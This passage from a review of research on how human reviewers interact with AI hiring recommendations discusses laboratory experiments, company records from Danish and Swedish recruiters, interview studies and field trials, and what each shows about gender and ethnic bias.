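A reviewer can follow an AI too little to benefit from its accuracy but enough to pick up its bias. Suppose managers choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman 52% of the time. They then start using an AI that recommends the woman in only 20% of these pairs, and they give its recommendations a weight of 0.1 and their own judgement a weight of 0.9. They will now pick the woman 48.8% of the time (0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 20%), so their small preference for women has become a small preference for men.

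This is probably what happened with the discriminatory AI. Its recommendations leaned the same way in pair after pair, and the professionals' own preference was weak enough for a slight influence to reverse it. The changes were probably only a few percentage points, because people responded little to even the strongest recommendations.

The same arithmetic can't easily explain the fair AI's effect. If the AI recommended women half the time, giving its recommendations a weight of 0.1 would lower the managers' rate only from 52% to 51.8%. The display marked gender as irrelevant, which may have prompted people to disregard it. The effect may also be due to chance, because a small preference can become undetectable without disappearing. The experiment did not test either explanation.

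The theory of group-blind scores also doesn't fit both results. It predicts that a score omitting gender and nationality won't correct a reviewer's false beliefs about either. The bias against Italians persisted, as predicted, but the bias against men did not.

### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Before the professionals chose anyone, the researchers asked how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and 10% said the same of nationality. When they stated a preference, 51% preferred men and 60% preferred Germans. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

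People's stated gender preferences predicted their choices poorly. The stated preference for men was strongest among human resources professionals, yet they favoured women when they chose without AI. In the group without AI, stated preferences predicted choices on nationality, age, income and interview score, but not on gender or education. An employer therefore can't reliably identify biased reviewers by asking them whom they prefer.

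Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory by Khan, who argued that an unbiased AI could help a prejudiced manager discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the manager will hire the man unless the woman seems better by at least 2 points. Working alone, the manager misjudges the woman as an 8 and the man as a 5, and hires the woman. An AI that reports the true scores corrects this error, so the manager hires the man.

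The experiment found no sign of this. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with the fair AI as with the discriminatory AI or no AI. That is reassuring, but the test was weak because Khan's manager relies on the AI's information to judge quality, and most of these professionals barely used that information.

This result also bears on selective adherence. The shorter paper concludes that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the discriminatory AI more often when it matched those preferences. But people who give all advice the same weight will still agree more often with advice that matches their preferences.

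Suppose one manager picks the man from 60% of pairs and another picks him from 40%. An AI that always recommends the man raises both figures by 5 percentage points. The first manager now agrees with the AI 65% of the time and the second 45%, although it influenced them equally. Under selective adherence, the AI would influence the first manager more than the second. In the experiment, the professionals' preferences mattered no more with an AI than without one. The results therefore support the view that people add a little of the AI's bias to their own more than the view that they choose which advice to follow.

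### Evidence for selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed their experiments to separate selective adherence from automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

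In the first study they did not, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. The second study, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, had the same result. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was similar whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. People may therefore use any outside advice to support a stereotype. If so, replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

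A third study, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate people who received childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in their jobs and training, so the study can't show that the scandal was the reason.

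Gaudeul and colleagues also review other research, which is mixed too. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition. Jussupow and colleagues found that people relied less on a gender-biased AI only if they were aware of gender stereotypes in society. Together with the weak correlations in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, these findings suggest that selective adherence occurs in some settings, but there is little direct evidence of it in hiring.

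### What professionals said about overriding an AI

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals after the experiment and held group discussions with them. Most were positive about using AI at work. They were most willing to use it to analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities. They doubted, for example, that an AI could rate an interview. They also believed they judged individual cases better than an AI could, although the professionals in the experiment had done no better than chance when working alone.

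The interviewees distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. A reviewer with this attitude might notice that a model favours men and still accept its recommendations if the employer seemed content with the results.

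They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether AI-supported decisions turned out to be correct. In the experiment, the researchers had told them they were free to disagree with the AI, but not what would count as a good reason for doing so.

All 13 people in these interviews had volunteered for further discussions. Their answers can suggest why reviewers behave as they do, but not how common each reason is. Participants had no real employer whose interests they could protect, so the experiment did not test whether loyalty to a company makes people accept a discriminatory recommendation.

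### Why other experiments found near-complete deference

In Wilson and colleagues' online experiment, severely biased advice changed the outcome in about 41 of every 100 trials. The comparable figure for the strongest recommendations in the European experiment was about 5 in 100. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap.

Pay is the most obvious difference, but it probably explains little. Wilson and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, while Gaudeul and colleagues paid participants according to the performance of the people they chose. Following the AI would have increased the professionals' earnings, so the incentive should have made them follow it more closely if they had known this. The incentive may instead have made them think harder about each choice.

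The amount of reading probably mattered more. The professionals compared two people on six facts in a small table, which takes a few seconds. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes to read five résumés, so a tick or a cross saved them much more effort.

Another difference is that Wilson and colleagues' main applicants were about equally qualified, while those in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, so participants usually had their own reason to prefer one. Those participants had also just written down what they were looking for, and the researchers had shown it back to them in a table, which may have encouraged them to stick to it.

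Disclosure may have made people more cautious about the discriminatory AI, but it can't explain why they also ignored the AI the researchers had described as fair. The plus and minus signs may have contributed in both cases. A participant who saw that an applicant had gained points for a high income could decide that income was irrelevant to adding up numbers and discount the grade.

Ordinary recruitment resembles both experiments. Applicants differ in merit, as in the European one, but managers have long CVs to read and little time, as in the American one. The software managers use is also unlikely to come with a warning that it discriminates. They may therefore follow a biased model more closely than the European professionals did, especially when applicants are hard to tell apart.

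### Balanced shortlists in 14 occupations

An employer can also try to influence a manager's choice by changing who is on the shortlist. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *What You See Is What You Get?*, before much the same team ran its experiment with real biographies. They asked more than 4,900 people on Mechanical Turk to help a friend find a worker, such as a plumber or a nanny. Each participant read eight fictional profiles and ranked the best four.

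The researchers wrote the profiles to be similar in quality, removed any that pilot participants ranked too often or too rarely, and randomly chose which had women's names and pronouns. For each occupation, 100 people saw a shortlist that was 25% female, 100 saw one that was 50% female, and 100 saw one that was 75% female. A group with no gender preference would pick women from the balanced shortlist about half the time.

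The table shows the results for balanced shortlists. An asterisk marks occupations where the number of women picked differed significantly from what chance would produce.

| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Women among the four picks | Women among first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | 46% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% | 54% |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47%* | 53% |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | 47% |
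| Software engineering manager | 27.0% | 48% | 48% |
| Neurologist | 29.4% | 49% | 51% |
| Physician | 40.0% | 51% | 51% |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45%* | 45% |
| Paediatrician | 52.8% | 51% | 56% |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60%* | 59% |
| Customer service representative | 63.7% | 48% | 50% |
| Administrative assistant | 71.7% | 54% | 59% |
| Elementary school teacher | 79.8% | 53% | 54% |
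| Nanny | 94.0% | 58%* | 53% |

In ten of the 14 occupations, people showed no clear preference for men or women. For example, women are about one in 20 orthopaedic surgeons, but they received 47% of the picks when they made up half of the shortlist. Peng and colleagues conclude that balancing a shortlist can correct for a heavily male or female pool of candidates if the people choosing have no strong preference. With only 100 people per shortlist, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so small preferences could have gone unnoticed.

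Participants showed the clearest preferences for female obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies. Their picks for these jobs were unbalanced even when the shortlist was balanced or 75% male, mainly because of female participants' choices. Many participants of both sexes explained that their friend would prefer a female gynaecologist, but few gave the equivalent reason for choosing a male urologist, which suggests that people are more open about some preferences than others.

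Among urologists, women received 47% of the picks, which is close to half, but six of the 100 participants picked no women, when chance would produce between one and two. A small group with a strong preference may barely change the average. In other occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out.

Preferences sometimes appeared only when the shortlist was unbalanced. Men picked fewer female dermatologists and urologists than expected when 75% of the shortlist was female, and more female physicians than expected when only 25% was female. They may have been trying to correct the imbalance.

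Peng and colleagues also report that bias disappeared among first choices, and they suggest that people rely on more objective criteria when picking a favourite. The figures only partly support this. Women were 58% of all picks for nanny and 53% of first choices, so the preference for them did shrink. For gynaecologist, they were 60% of all picks and 59% of first choices, so the preference barely changed. It lost statistical significance mainly because there were a quarter as many picks to analyse.

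These results are close to the best case for balanced shortlists because random assignment made the women on the list as well qualified as the men. When an employer has to lower the cut-off to find enough women, a manager who agrees with the software about merit may reject many of them, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis showed. The researchers also acknowledge that few employers could find enough female plumbers to fill half a shortlist.

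### Moving women up a ranking

When there aren't enough women for a balanced shortlist, an employer or a hiring platform can move the available women nearer the top. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju tested this in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), using profiles from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help with everyday jobs. The 1,079 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, ranked their top four choices from a list of ten people. Each participant did this for shopping, event staffing and moving assistance.

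Every list contained seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half of TaskRabbit's own ranking. Some participants saw that ranking, some saw a random order, and others saw a fair ranking, which ordered people by TaskRabbit's relevance score but moved women up where necessary to keep their share near 42%, as on the whole website. Participants saw all ten profiles on a single page, with each person's reviews, reliability and number of completed tasks.

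| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order | Women among all four picks: TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair ranking greatly increased women's share of first choices, bringing it close to their 30% share of the list in all three jobs. Their share of all four picks rose by only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. The ranking would therefore help women more when a customer hires one mover than when a company hires four.

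In every job, a random order achieved at least half of the fair ranking's improvement in first choices. Much of that improvement therefore came from removing women's disadvantage in TaskRabbit's ranking. Participants had reason to take the order seriously, because the researchers told them that the algorithm had analysed full résumés, which the participants couldn't see.

The women's profiles also affected the results. The researchers used three sets of ten people. In one set, the men had generally completed many more tasks than the women, and the fair ranking raised women's share of the four picks for moving assistance from 16.5% to only 18.4%. The share rose more, from 11.9% to 21.6%, in a set where neither the men nor the women had much experience but TaskRabbit had ranked the women last.

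In the remaining set, the women had strong profiles and participants already picked them often. The fair ranking made little difference, and for event staffing it slightly reduced women's share of the four picks, from 49.2% to 46.9%. Sühr and colleagues found that fair ranking helped most when women had records similar to men's but ranked lower.

To separate the effect of gender from everything else in the profiles, the researchers repeated the experiment with the genders swapped, so that each list had seven women and three men. With the fair ranking, the minority candidates for event staffing received 32.4% of the four picks when they were women and 27.6% when the same profiles belonged to men. For moving assistance the pattern reversed, with 28.5% for women and 30.9% for men. After accounting for the profiles and their order, the researchers also found that participants were less likely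 to pick women for moving assistance than for event staffing. A higher ranking reduced the effect of this preference but did not remove it.

Some participants had their own ideas about what was fair. A few picked people from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced workers a chance. Others knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it by favouring the other for a different job. Their choices could look balanced across all three jobs, but a woman who offered only moving assistance would still have been at a disadvantage.

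## Records of recruiters working with AI in real organisations

Company records show what recruiters do with a model's output when they have a real vacancy to fill, which none of the people in these experiments had. But companies rarely decide at random who uses the software, so recruiters who use it may differ in other ways from those who don't.

### 58,765 vacancies at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers' records from Jobindex cover 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For 37,070 of these, recruiters checked the recommender's list of 100 CVs before searching by hand, and for the other 21,695 they skipped the list. On average they contacted 23 candidates per vacancy.

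Jobindex recruits for other companies. Its recruiters contact suitable people and encourage them to apply, according to an earlier interview study, *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025). Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hire, so the records show who was invited to apply but not who got the job.

The researchers recorded which candidates' CVs appeared on the recruiter's screen, which CVs the recruiter clicked on for more detail, and which candidates the recruiter contacted. For each stage, the table shows women's chance of reaching it divided by men's, averaged across months.

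| Stage | Recruiter skipped the list | Recruiter checked the list: candidates from the list | Recruiter checked the list: candidates from the later search | Recruiter checked the list: all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Clicked | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers estimated what an automated decision would have produced by taking the recommender's highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, as many as the recruiter had contacted. The ratio for these candidates was 0.70 across all vacancies and 0.71 across those where the recruiter checked the list.

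The comparison with the automated decision is good evidence for human review. Women were 29% less likely than men to be among the software's top picks (a ratio of 0.71) and 15% less likely to be contacted by recruiters (a ratio of 0.85), so the recruiters removed about half of the disparity. Differences between vacancies can't explain this, because both figures come from the same 37,070 vacancies.

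Most of the improvement came from candidates the recruiters found themselves. The overall ratio of 0.85 is much closer to the 0.88 for the later search than to the 0.79 for the list, which implies that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list. For a manager who can only accept or reject names on a shortlist, the smaller improvement, from 0.71 to 0.79, is more relevant.

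### How recruiters corrected a bias they could not see

Women's share generally rose as recruiters looked more closely. Among candidates from the list, the ratio was 0.65 for the CVs recruiters viewed, 0.74 for those they clicked on and 0.79 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the extra scrutiny made the choices fairer, and suggest recruiters may have wanted a diverse set of candidates, consciously or not.

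That would have been hard to do deliberately, because the portal hides names, photographs and gender, although education and past jobs can hint at gender. Alternatively, the recommender may have ranked women lower than their qualifications deserved. The women who still reached the list would then have been better qualified than the men around them, and a recruiter judging only by qualifications would have picked them more often. The records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they contain no independent measure of how well each candidate suited the job.

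Either way, the result may not apply to reviewers who can see names and faces. The recruiters at Jobindex could not see them, which removed the most obvious way for them to add their own bias. They therefore had more opportunity to correct the software's bias than to make it worse.

### Whether seeing the list made recruiters fairer

Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters working with the recommender produce fairer results than recruiters alone, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Recruiters who checked the list reached a ratio of 0.854, compared with 0.813 for those who skipped it, a difference of 0.041. In the text, Kaya and Bogers give the difference as 0.063 and call it statistically significant, but 0.063 is the difference between the later search and the vacancies where recruiters skipped the list. It is therefore unclear whether the difference of 0.041 is significant.

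The recruiters also chose when to use the list. If they tended to check it for vacancies that suited more of the women in the database, the ratio would have been higher even if the list had no effect.

The software's recommendations suggest that this happened. It produced a list for every vacancy, including those where the recruiter ignored it. The full lists of 100 had a ratio of 0.642 across all vacancies and 0.659 where recruiters checked the list, which implies a ratio of about 0.61 for the rest. The software's lists were therefore fairer, by almost 0.05, for the vacancies where recruiters chose to use it. This gap is slightly larger than the 0.041 difference between the recruiters' own results.

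The calculation is rough because it weights every vacancy equally, whereas Kaya and Bogers averaged monthly ratios. Repeating it with only the top-ranked candidates gives a difference of about 0.03, which would still account for most of the gap. The mix of vacancies could therefore explain most or all of the apparent benefit of seeing the list.

The later search had a higher ratio, 0.88, which the mix of vacancies is less likely to explain fully. But these recruiters had already taken some candidates from a list with too few women. If they then looked for good candidates the list had missed, they would have found more women without becoming any fairer in general.

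Results also improved over time for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters gradually learned the recommender's strengths and weaknesses. This can't be the whole explanation, because the recommended lists for these vacancies also became more balanced, even though Jobindex never retrained the model. A change in who had CVs in the database could have improved both the lists and the results.

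### What the Danish ratios leave out

The Jobindex comparison includes everyone with a CV online, qualified or not, so a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that recruiters treated women unfairly.

Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing candidates within each of 87 job categories. Women were contacted more often than men, relative to their numbers, in only 13. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.37 in telecommunications, but 1.39 for executives and board members. These figures don't separate vacancies where the recruiter used the list from those where they skipped it, so they can't show whether assistance helped women in male-dominated jobs.

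Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the disparity from one vacancy to another, possibly because the recruiters all used the same search engine. Jobindex therefore couldn't solve the problem by retraining a few biased recruiters.

Contacting women at a more equal rate didn't seem to make recruiters less successful at getting candidates interested. About 15% of the people they contacted replied positively, and this share was very slightly higher when the ratio was higher (a correlation of 0.067). A positive reply only means that the candidate liked the suggestion, so it is weak evidence of whether the candidate was right for the job.

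One of the two researchers, Mesut Kaya, works for Jobindex, and only Kaya had access to the data. Jobindex has an interest in showing that its recruiters and software work well together. But the paper also reports that the company's recommender is less fair than its recruiters, a finding the company would have little reason to exaggerate.

The study covers only gender. In a survey of 246 jobseekers for the earlier interview study, 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and age was by far the most commonly suspected cause.

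### A Swedish food retailer

Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, studied one of Sweden's largest food retailers while it was introducing algorithmic recruitment. They used job applications and employment records to compare the new process with the traditional one, and found that the new process reduced diversity, although the company had intended it to increase diversity. They concluded that the main cause was the way managers and the algorithm interacted, rather than bias in the algorithm.

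The Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, an interview with Moa Bursell, describes the process. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, filled in a questionnaire about the mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements, and recruiting managers received a list of the qualified candidates.

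People with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as other applicants, and the list included them in proportion to their numbers. The managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them when deciding whom to interview. They did not reject a disproportionate share of the women on the list. When managers controlled the whole process, the result was more diverse than when they chose from the list.

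Managers choosing from the algorithm's list therefore selected a less diverse group than either managers or the algorithm would have alone. Suppose a quarter of applicants have non-European-sounding names and the list preserves that share. Inviting everyone on the list would give this group 25% of the interviews. If managers gave the group 22% when working alone and 15% when choosing from the list, then adding a fair algorithm would have reduced the group's share, and so would adding human review to the algorithm.

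A weighted average of the manager's own choices and the model's always falls between the two, so it can't produce this result. The Danish ratio of 0.85 also falls outside that range, but on the fairer side.

Bursell and Roumbanis use the term *meta-algorithmic judgement* in analysing how managers respond to automation, but their data don't show why the managers rejected these candidates. Bursell suggests that managers who run the whole process may have their own ways of creating diversity, even if these are not the most meritocratic. Or the list may have changed what managers thought their job was. If the algorithm has already established that everyone is qualified, a manager may pay less attention to qualifications and more to personal impressions, which leaves more room for prejudice.

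The comparison between the old and new processes has the same weakness as the one between Danish recruiters who checked the list and those who skipped it. The company did not run a randomised trial, so the two processes may have handled different vacancies or applicants. This problem has less effect on the finding that managers rejected a disproportionate share of one group from the list, because that finding is based on the same candidates at both stages. Even so, candidates with equal test results may still have differed in work experience or other things the managers might have considered.

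The Danish and Swedish results conflict less than they appear to, because the Danish study measured only gender and the Swedish managers treated women on the list proportionately. The disparity in Sweden concerned ethnicity, as signalled by names, which Jobindex hides from its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers also cite research on real recruitment platforms in which recruiters sent 4% to 19% fewer messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds than to other citizens. Human review may therefore be more likely to reduce a disparity when reviewers have no strong preference about the group concerned or can't tell who belongs to it.

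### Managers who overrode a job test

Neither study measured how well the successful candidates did their jobs, which matters because an employer might accept more human discretion if it led to better hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), an influential older study, found that discretion often led to worse hires at 15 firms recruiting for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work.

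The firms introduced an online test that covered technical skills, personality and cognitive ability. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red. About 48% were rated green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Hiring managers saw the rating alongside the usual interviews and CVs, and could hire whomever they preferred.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

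Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers overrode the ratings. They counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant passed over for a lower-rated hire, counting each hire separately, and divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose four green and four yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires two of each. Each yellow hire was chosen over two green applicants, which makes four exceptions. Hiring all four yellow applicants would have made 16, so the exception rate is 25%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

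Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher still had hires who stayed for about 6% less time. The researchers also compared applicants hired as exceptions with applicants a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than the red ones. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed only about 4% longer than the yellow ones, and that estimate was imprecise.

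Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that exceptions improved it. They concluded that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they knew something the test didn't.

The firms did not assign discretion to managers at random. The records also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job would look the same as one who had ignored them. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes rejected offers a less likely explanation. The result may not apply to more skilled work, where a manager's own knowledge could be more valuable, or to managers who supervise the people they hire.

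Longer stays also do not show that hiring was fairer. Hoffman and colleagues did not compare the treatment of applicants by race or gender, so the exceptions could have reduced or increased a disparity. They use "bias" to mean any preference or mistake that leads a manager away from the employer's interests, which includes favouring a demographic group, favouring people with similar hobbies, and overconfidence.

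For example, Bursell warns that older people may do worse on online tests because they have weaker online skills, even when the job doesn't require them. A manager who overrode the ratings to hire older applicants would then narrow the gap between age groups. If those workers left sooner, the employer could keep its staff longer by no longer letting the manager override the ratings, but fewer older applicants would be hired.

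*Better Together* (2025) suggests that software can also improve recruiters' choices. Recruiters who saw a report on an AI-led interview shortlisted people who were more likely to pass the final interview than those chosen by recruiters who saw only résumés.

### What recruiters do with a ranking

Company records show whom recruiters selected but rarely why. For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 US recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. All handled large numbers of candidates, and 36 used LinkedIn Recruiter, which finds, filters and recommends people based on their profiles.

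Most of these recruiters used the software to find people with the right skills and then applied their own knowledge of what the hiring manager wanted. Some estimated candidates' ages from their graduation years, or judged from a photograph whether someone had enough "polish". A legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to interview at a conservative law firm if the candidate's profile showed support for Black Lives Matter. Another recruiter, filling jobs in China, Japan and Singapore, said a hiring manager had indirectly asked for only Asian applicants.

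Recruiters also departed from the software's recommendations when trying to increase diversity. Eighteen said managers had told them directly to find candidates of particular races or genders. To do this, some searched profiles for groups such as Black business student associations. Recruiters' freedom to override a ranking can therefore help a group in one search and exclude it in another, depending on what the manager asks for.

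Six of the recruiters kept strictly to the requirements in the job description. Some worked under close instructions from hiring managers, and others knew too little about the employer to do anything else. Employers want a person involved partly because a recruiter understands the organisation in ways that software can't. That understanding also let recruiters in these interviews act on a manager's prejudices before the manager had seen any candidates.

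The recruiters in a more recent study used AI more heavily and often checked it less. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about generative AI, such as chatbots and tools that summarise interviews. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. Yet one said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because the agent did only what she told it. Another said she didn't need to double-check the candidates her AI filter had removed.

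These two habits have different effects on discrimination. An interviewer may notice when the AI has wrongly approved a candidate, but a candidate it wrongly removes never meets anyone who could correct the mistake.

AI also influenced decisions without recommending anyone. The recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and *rubrics*, the lists of criteria on which interviewers score candidates. One recruitment director said his team had scored candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had checked. Its seventh item was irrelevant, and the interviewers had never asked about it. Other recruiters passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, and one said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

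A manager who has never seen a model's score may still be using criteria that a model wrote, or reading a model's account of an interview. This makes it harder to find decisions in a company's records that were made without AI and can serve as a baseline. An employer that tested its software only for biased scores would miss any bias introduced through the criteria or the interview accounts.

Some recruiters thought that AI had made them fairer. One executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because a colleague already knew the applicant. The executive changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on a take-home test. The director with the faulty rubric also hoped that AI would find good candidates whom his recruiters had overlooked because of their biases.

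Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people. They found 19 by contacting 560 people through LinkedIn, and the other three through personal contacts and referrals. They interviewed only people who used generative AI in hiring, so the results can't show how common these habits are among recruiters in general. Recruiters may also have described their work as more careful than it was, although several admitted to checking very little.

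The same recruiters could rely heavily on AI at one stage of hiring and distrust anything that looked AI-written at the next. Many believed that applicants were using chatbots to tailor their CVs to the job description, so they had become suspicious of CVs that matched it too well. One treated bold text as a warning sign. Because they trusted CVs less, they fell back on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and their sense of who would fit the company's culture. Several saw judging cultural fit as the part of their job that AI could not replace.

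Surati and colleagues warn that this could increase discrimination, since judgements of cultural fit are a well-known source of bias. One recruiter said the same of her own decisions, describing her bias as "so imbued in all of our hiring". If managers at the Swedish retailer also chose by fit once the algorithm had assessed qualifications, that could explain why they rejected so many people with non-European-sounding names. This is a guess, because the Swedish study did not record the managers' reasons and neither interview study recorded whom the recruiters selected.

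## Field experiments with real applicants

Researchers usually can't use company records, such as those from the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, to separate the software's effect from recruiters' choices about when to use it. In a field experiment, they avoid this problem by choosing at random which applicants or recruiters get the software. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in other respects, so a difference in outcomes must come from the software.

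Laboratory experiments, like field experiments, assign people at random, but their applicants are usually invented and can't react. In a field experiment, a real applicant who distrusts AI can abandon the application, and the employer can see who accepts an offer and how long they stay.

To learn whether assisted decisions are fairer than unaided ones, researchers have to randomise whether the reviewer sees the model's output. Several of the best-known field experiments randomise something else, such as what applicants believe about the process, who picks people for interview, or who interviews them.

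### Who finishes the application

AI can change who gets hired before anyone reviews an application. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States in the winter of 2021–22. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest, 76% of them men, to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some applicants, chosen at random, that AI software would evaluate their answers, and the rest that a hiring team would. The questions and the website were the same for everyone.

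When applicants expected a hiring team, 52% of women and 60% of men finished. When they expected AI, about 69% of women and 48% of men did. Men's lead of 9 percentage points became a lead of about 22 points for women. The paper reports that women's completion rate was 27 to 30 points higher than men's with AI, but this figure is how much the gap changed between the two conditions.

The effect on the applicant pool was smaller because few women had expressed interest. Women made up 22% of those who finished when applicants expected a hiring team and 29% when they expected AI, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = .11). Part of the increase came from men dropping out, which an employer might not welcome.

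The researchers think women finished more often because they expected less bias from AI. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a human evaluator than from AI, while men expected about the same from both. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on AI's reputation rather than on how a particular model behaves, and just as many women would have finished with a model biased against them, as long as they didn't know about the bias.

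Two later trials found that automated interviews deterred women slightly more than men. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues received 3,296 applications for three technology jobs in 2024. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview (answering questions online without an interviewer), a live online interview, or no interview. The recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and the live interview reduced it by 17. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

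In one of the two trials in *Better Together*, a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI completed it. Women were about 1.4 percentage points more likely than men to drop out.

These results may be consistent with the web developer trial, where applicants answered the same written questions in both conditions and only who they were told would evaluate them changed. The later trials also changed what applicants had to do. Women may prefer an AI evaluator to a human one and still dislike recording answers alone. An employer that introduces AI evaluation and recorded answers together could therefore lose the women it hoped to attract.

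### Showing evaluators an AI score

Avery and colleagues then tested AI-assisted decisions directly. They recruited 507 people who worked in the technology industry, 84% of whom were or had been involved in hiring. Each evaluator read the answers and a short profile of two men and two women from the web developer trial, then rated each applicant's likely performance from 0 to 100. The researchers told the evaluators, truthfully, that their ratings would help decide who moved on to the next stage.

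The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to see the applicants' first names, first names and an AI score out of 100, or neither names nor scores. The commercial software that produced the scores rated men and women about equally, with averages of 30 for men and 32 for women.

| What evaluators saw | Men's average rating minus women's | Is the gap statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
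| Names, no AI score | 2.9 points | Yes (p = .03) |
| Names and AI score | 1.1 points | No (p = .61) |
| No names, no AI score | 0.2 points | No (p = .92) |

The evaluators rated women lower than men when they could see applicants' names, but not when the names were hidden. With the AI score, the gap was smaller and no longer significant.

The paper concludes that the AI score closed the gap, but the evidence for the average applicant is weaker than that, because the gaps with and without the score didn't differ significantly (p = .22). The evidence is stronger at the 90th percentile of ratings, where the gap shifted by 6.6 points in women's favour when evaluators saw the AI score (p = .02). The highest ratings matter most to an employer drawing up a shortlist, but this was the only significant result among the researchers' four comparisons.

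The average results fit the weighted average described earlier. The evaluators gave an average rating of 73 without the AI score and 56 with it, while the AI's own average was 31, so they moved about 40% of the way towards the AI. With a human gap of 2.9 points, an AI gap of −2 and a weight of 0.4, the expected gap is 0.6 × 2.9 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.9 points, and the actual gap was 1.1. This is only a rough check, because the evaluators may have lowered their ratings just to match the AI's harsher scale.

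About 40% of evaluators said that men in general were better at web development, and their ratings changed the most. Without the AI score, they rated women 5.6 points lower than men. With it, the gap was 0.6 points. Evaluators who saw no difference in skill between men and women treated them about equally with or without the score. These results are the opposite of what selective adherence would predict, which is that prejudiced evaluators would ignore a score that contradicted their beliefs. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

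One reason may be that each score described an individual. The evaluators saw separate scores for two men and two women, and could see that the women often scored as well as the men. Gillis and colleagues' theory instead considers group-blind averages, which do not correct false beliefs. The result also resembles that of the European laboratory experiment in which fair AI advice removed a gender preference, although that preference was for women.

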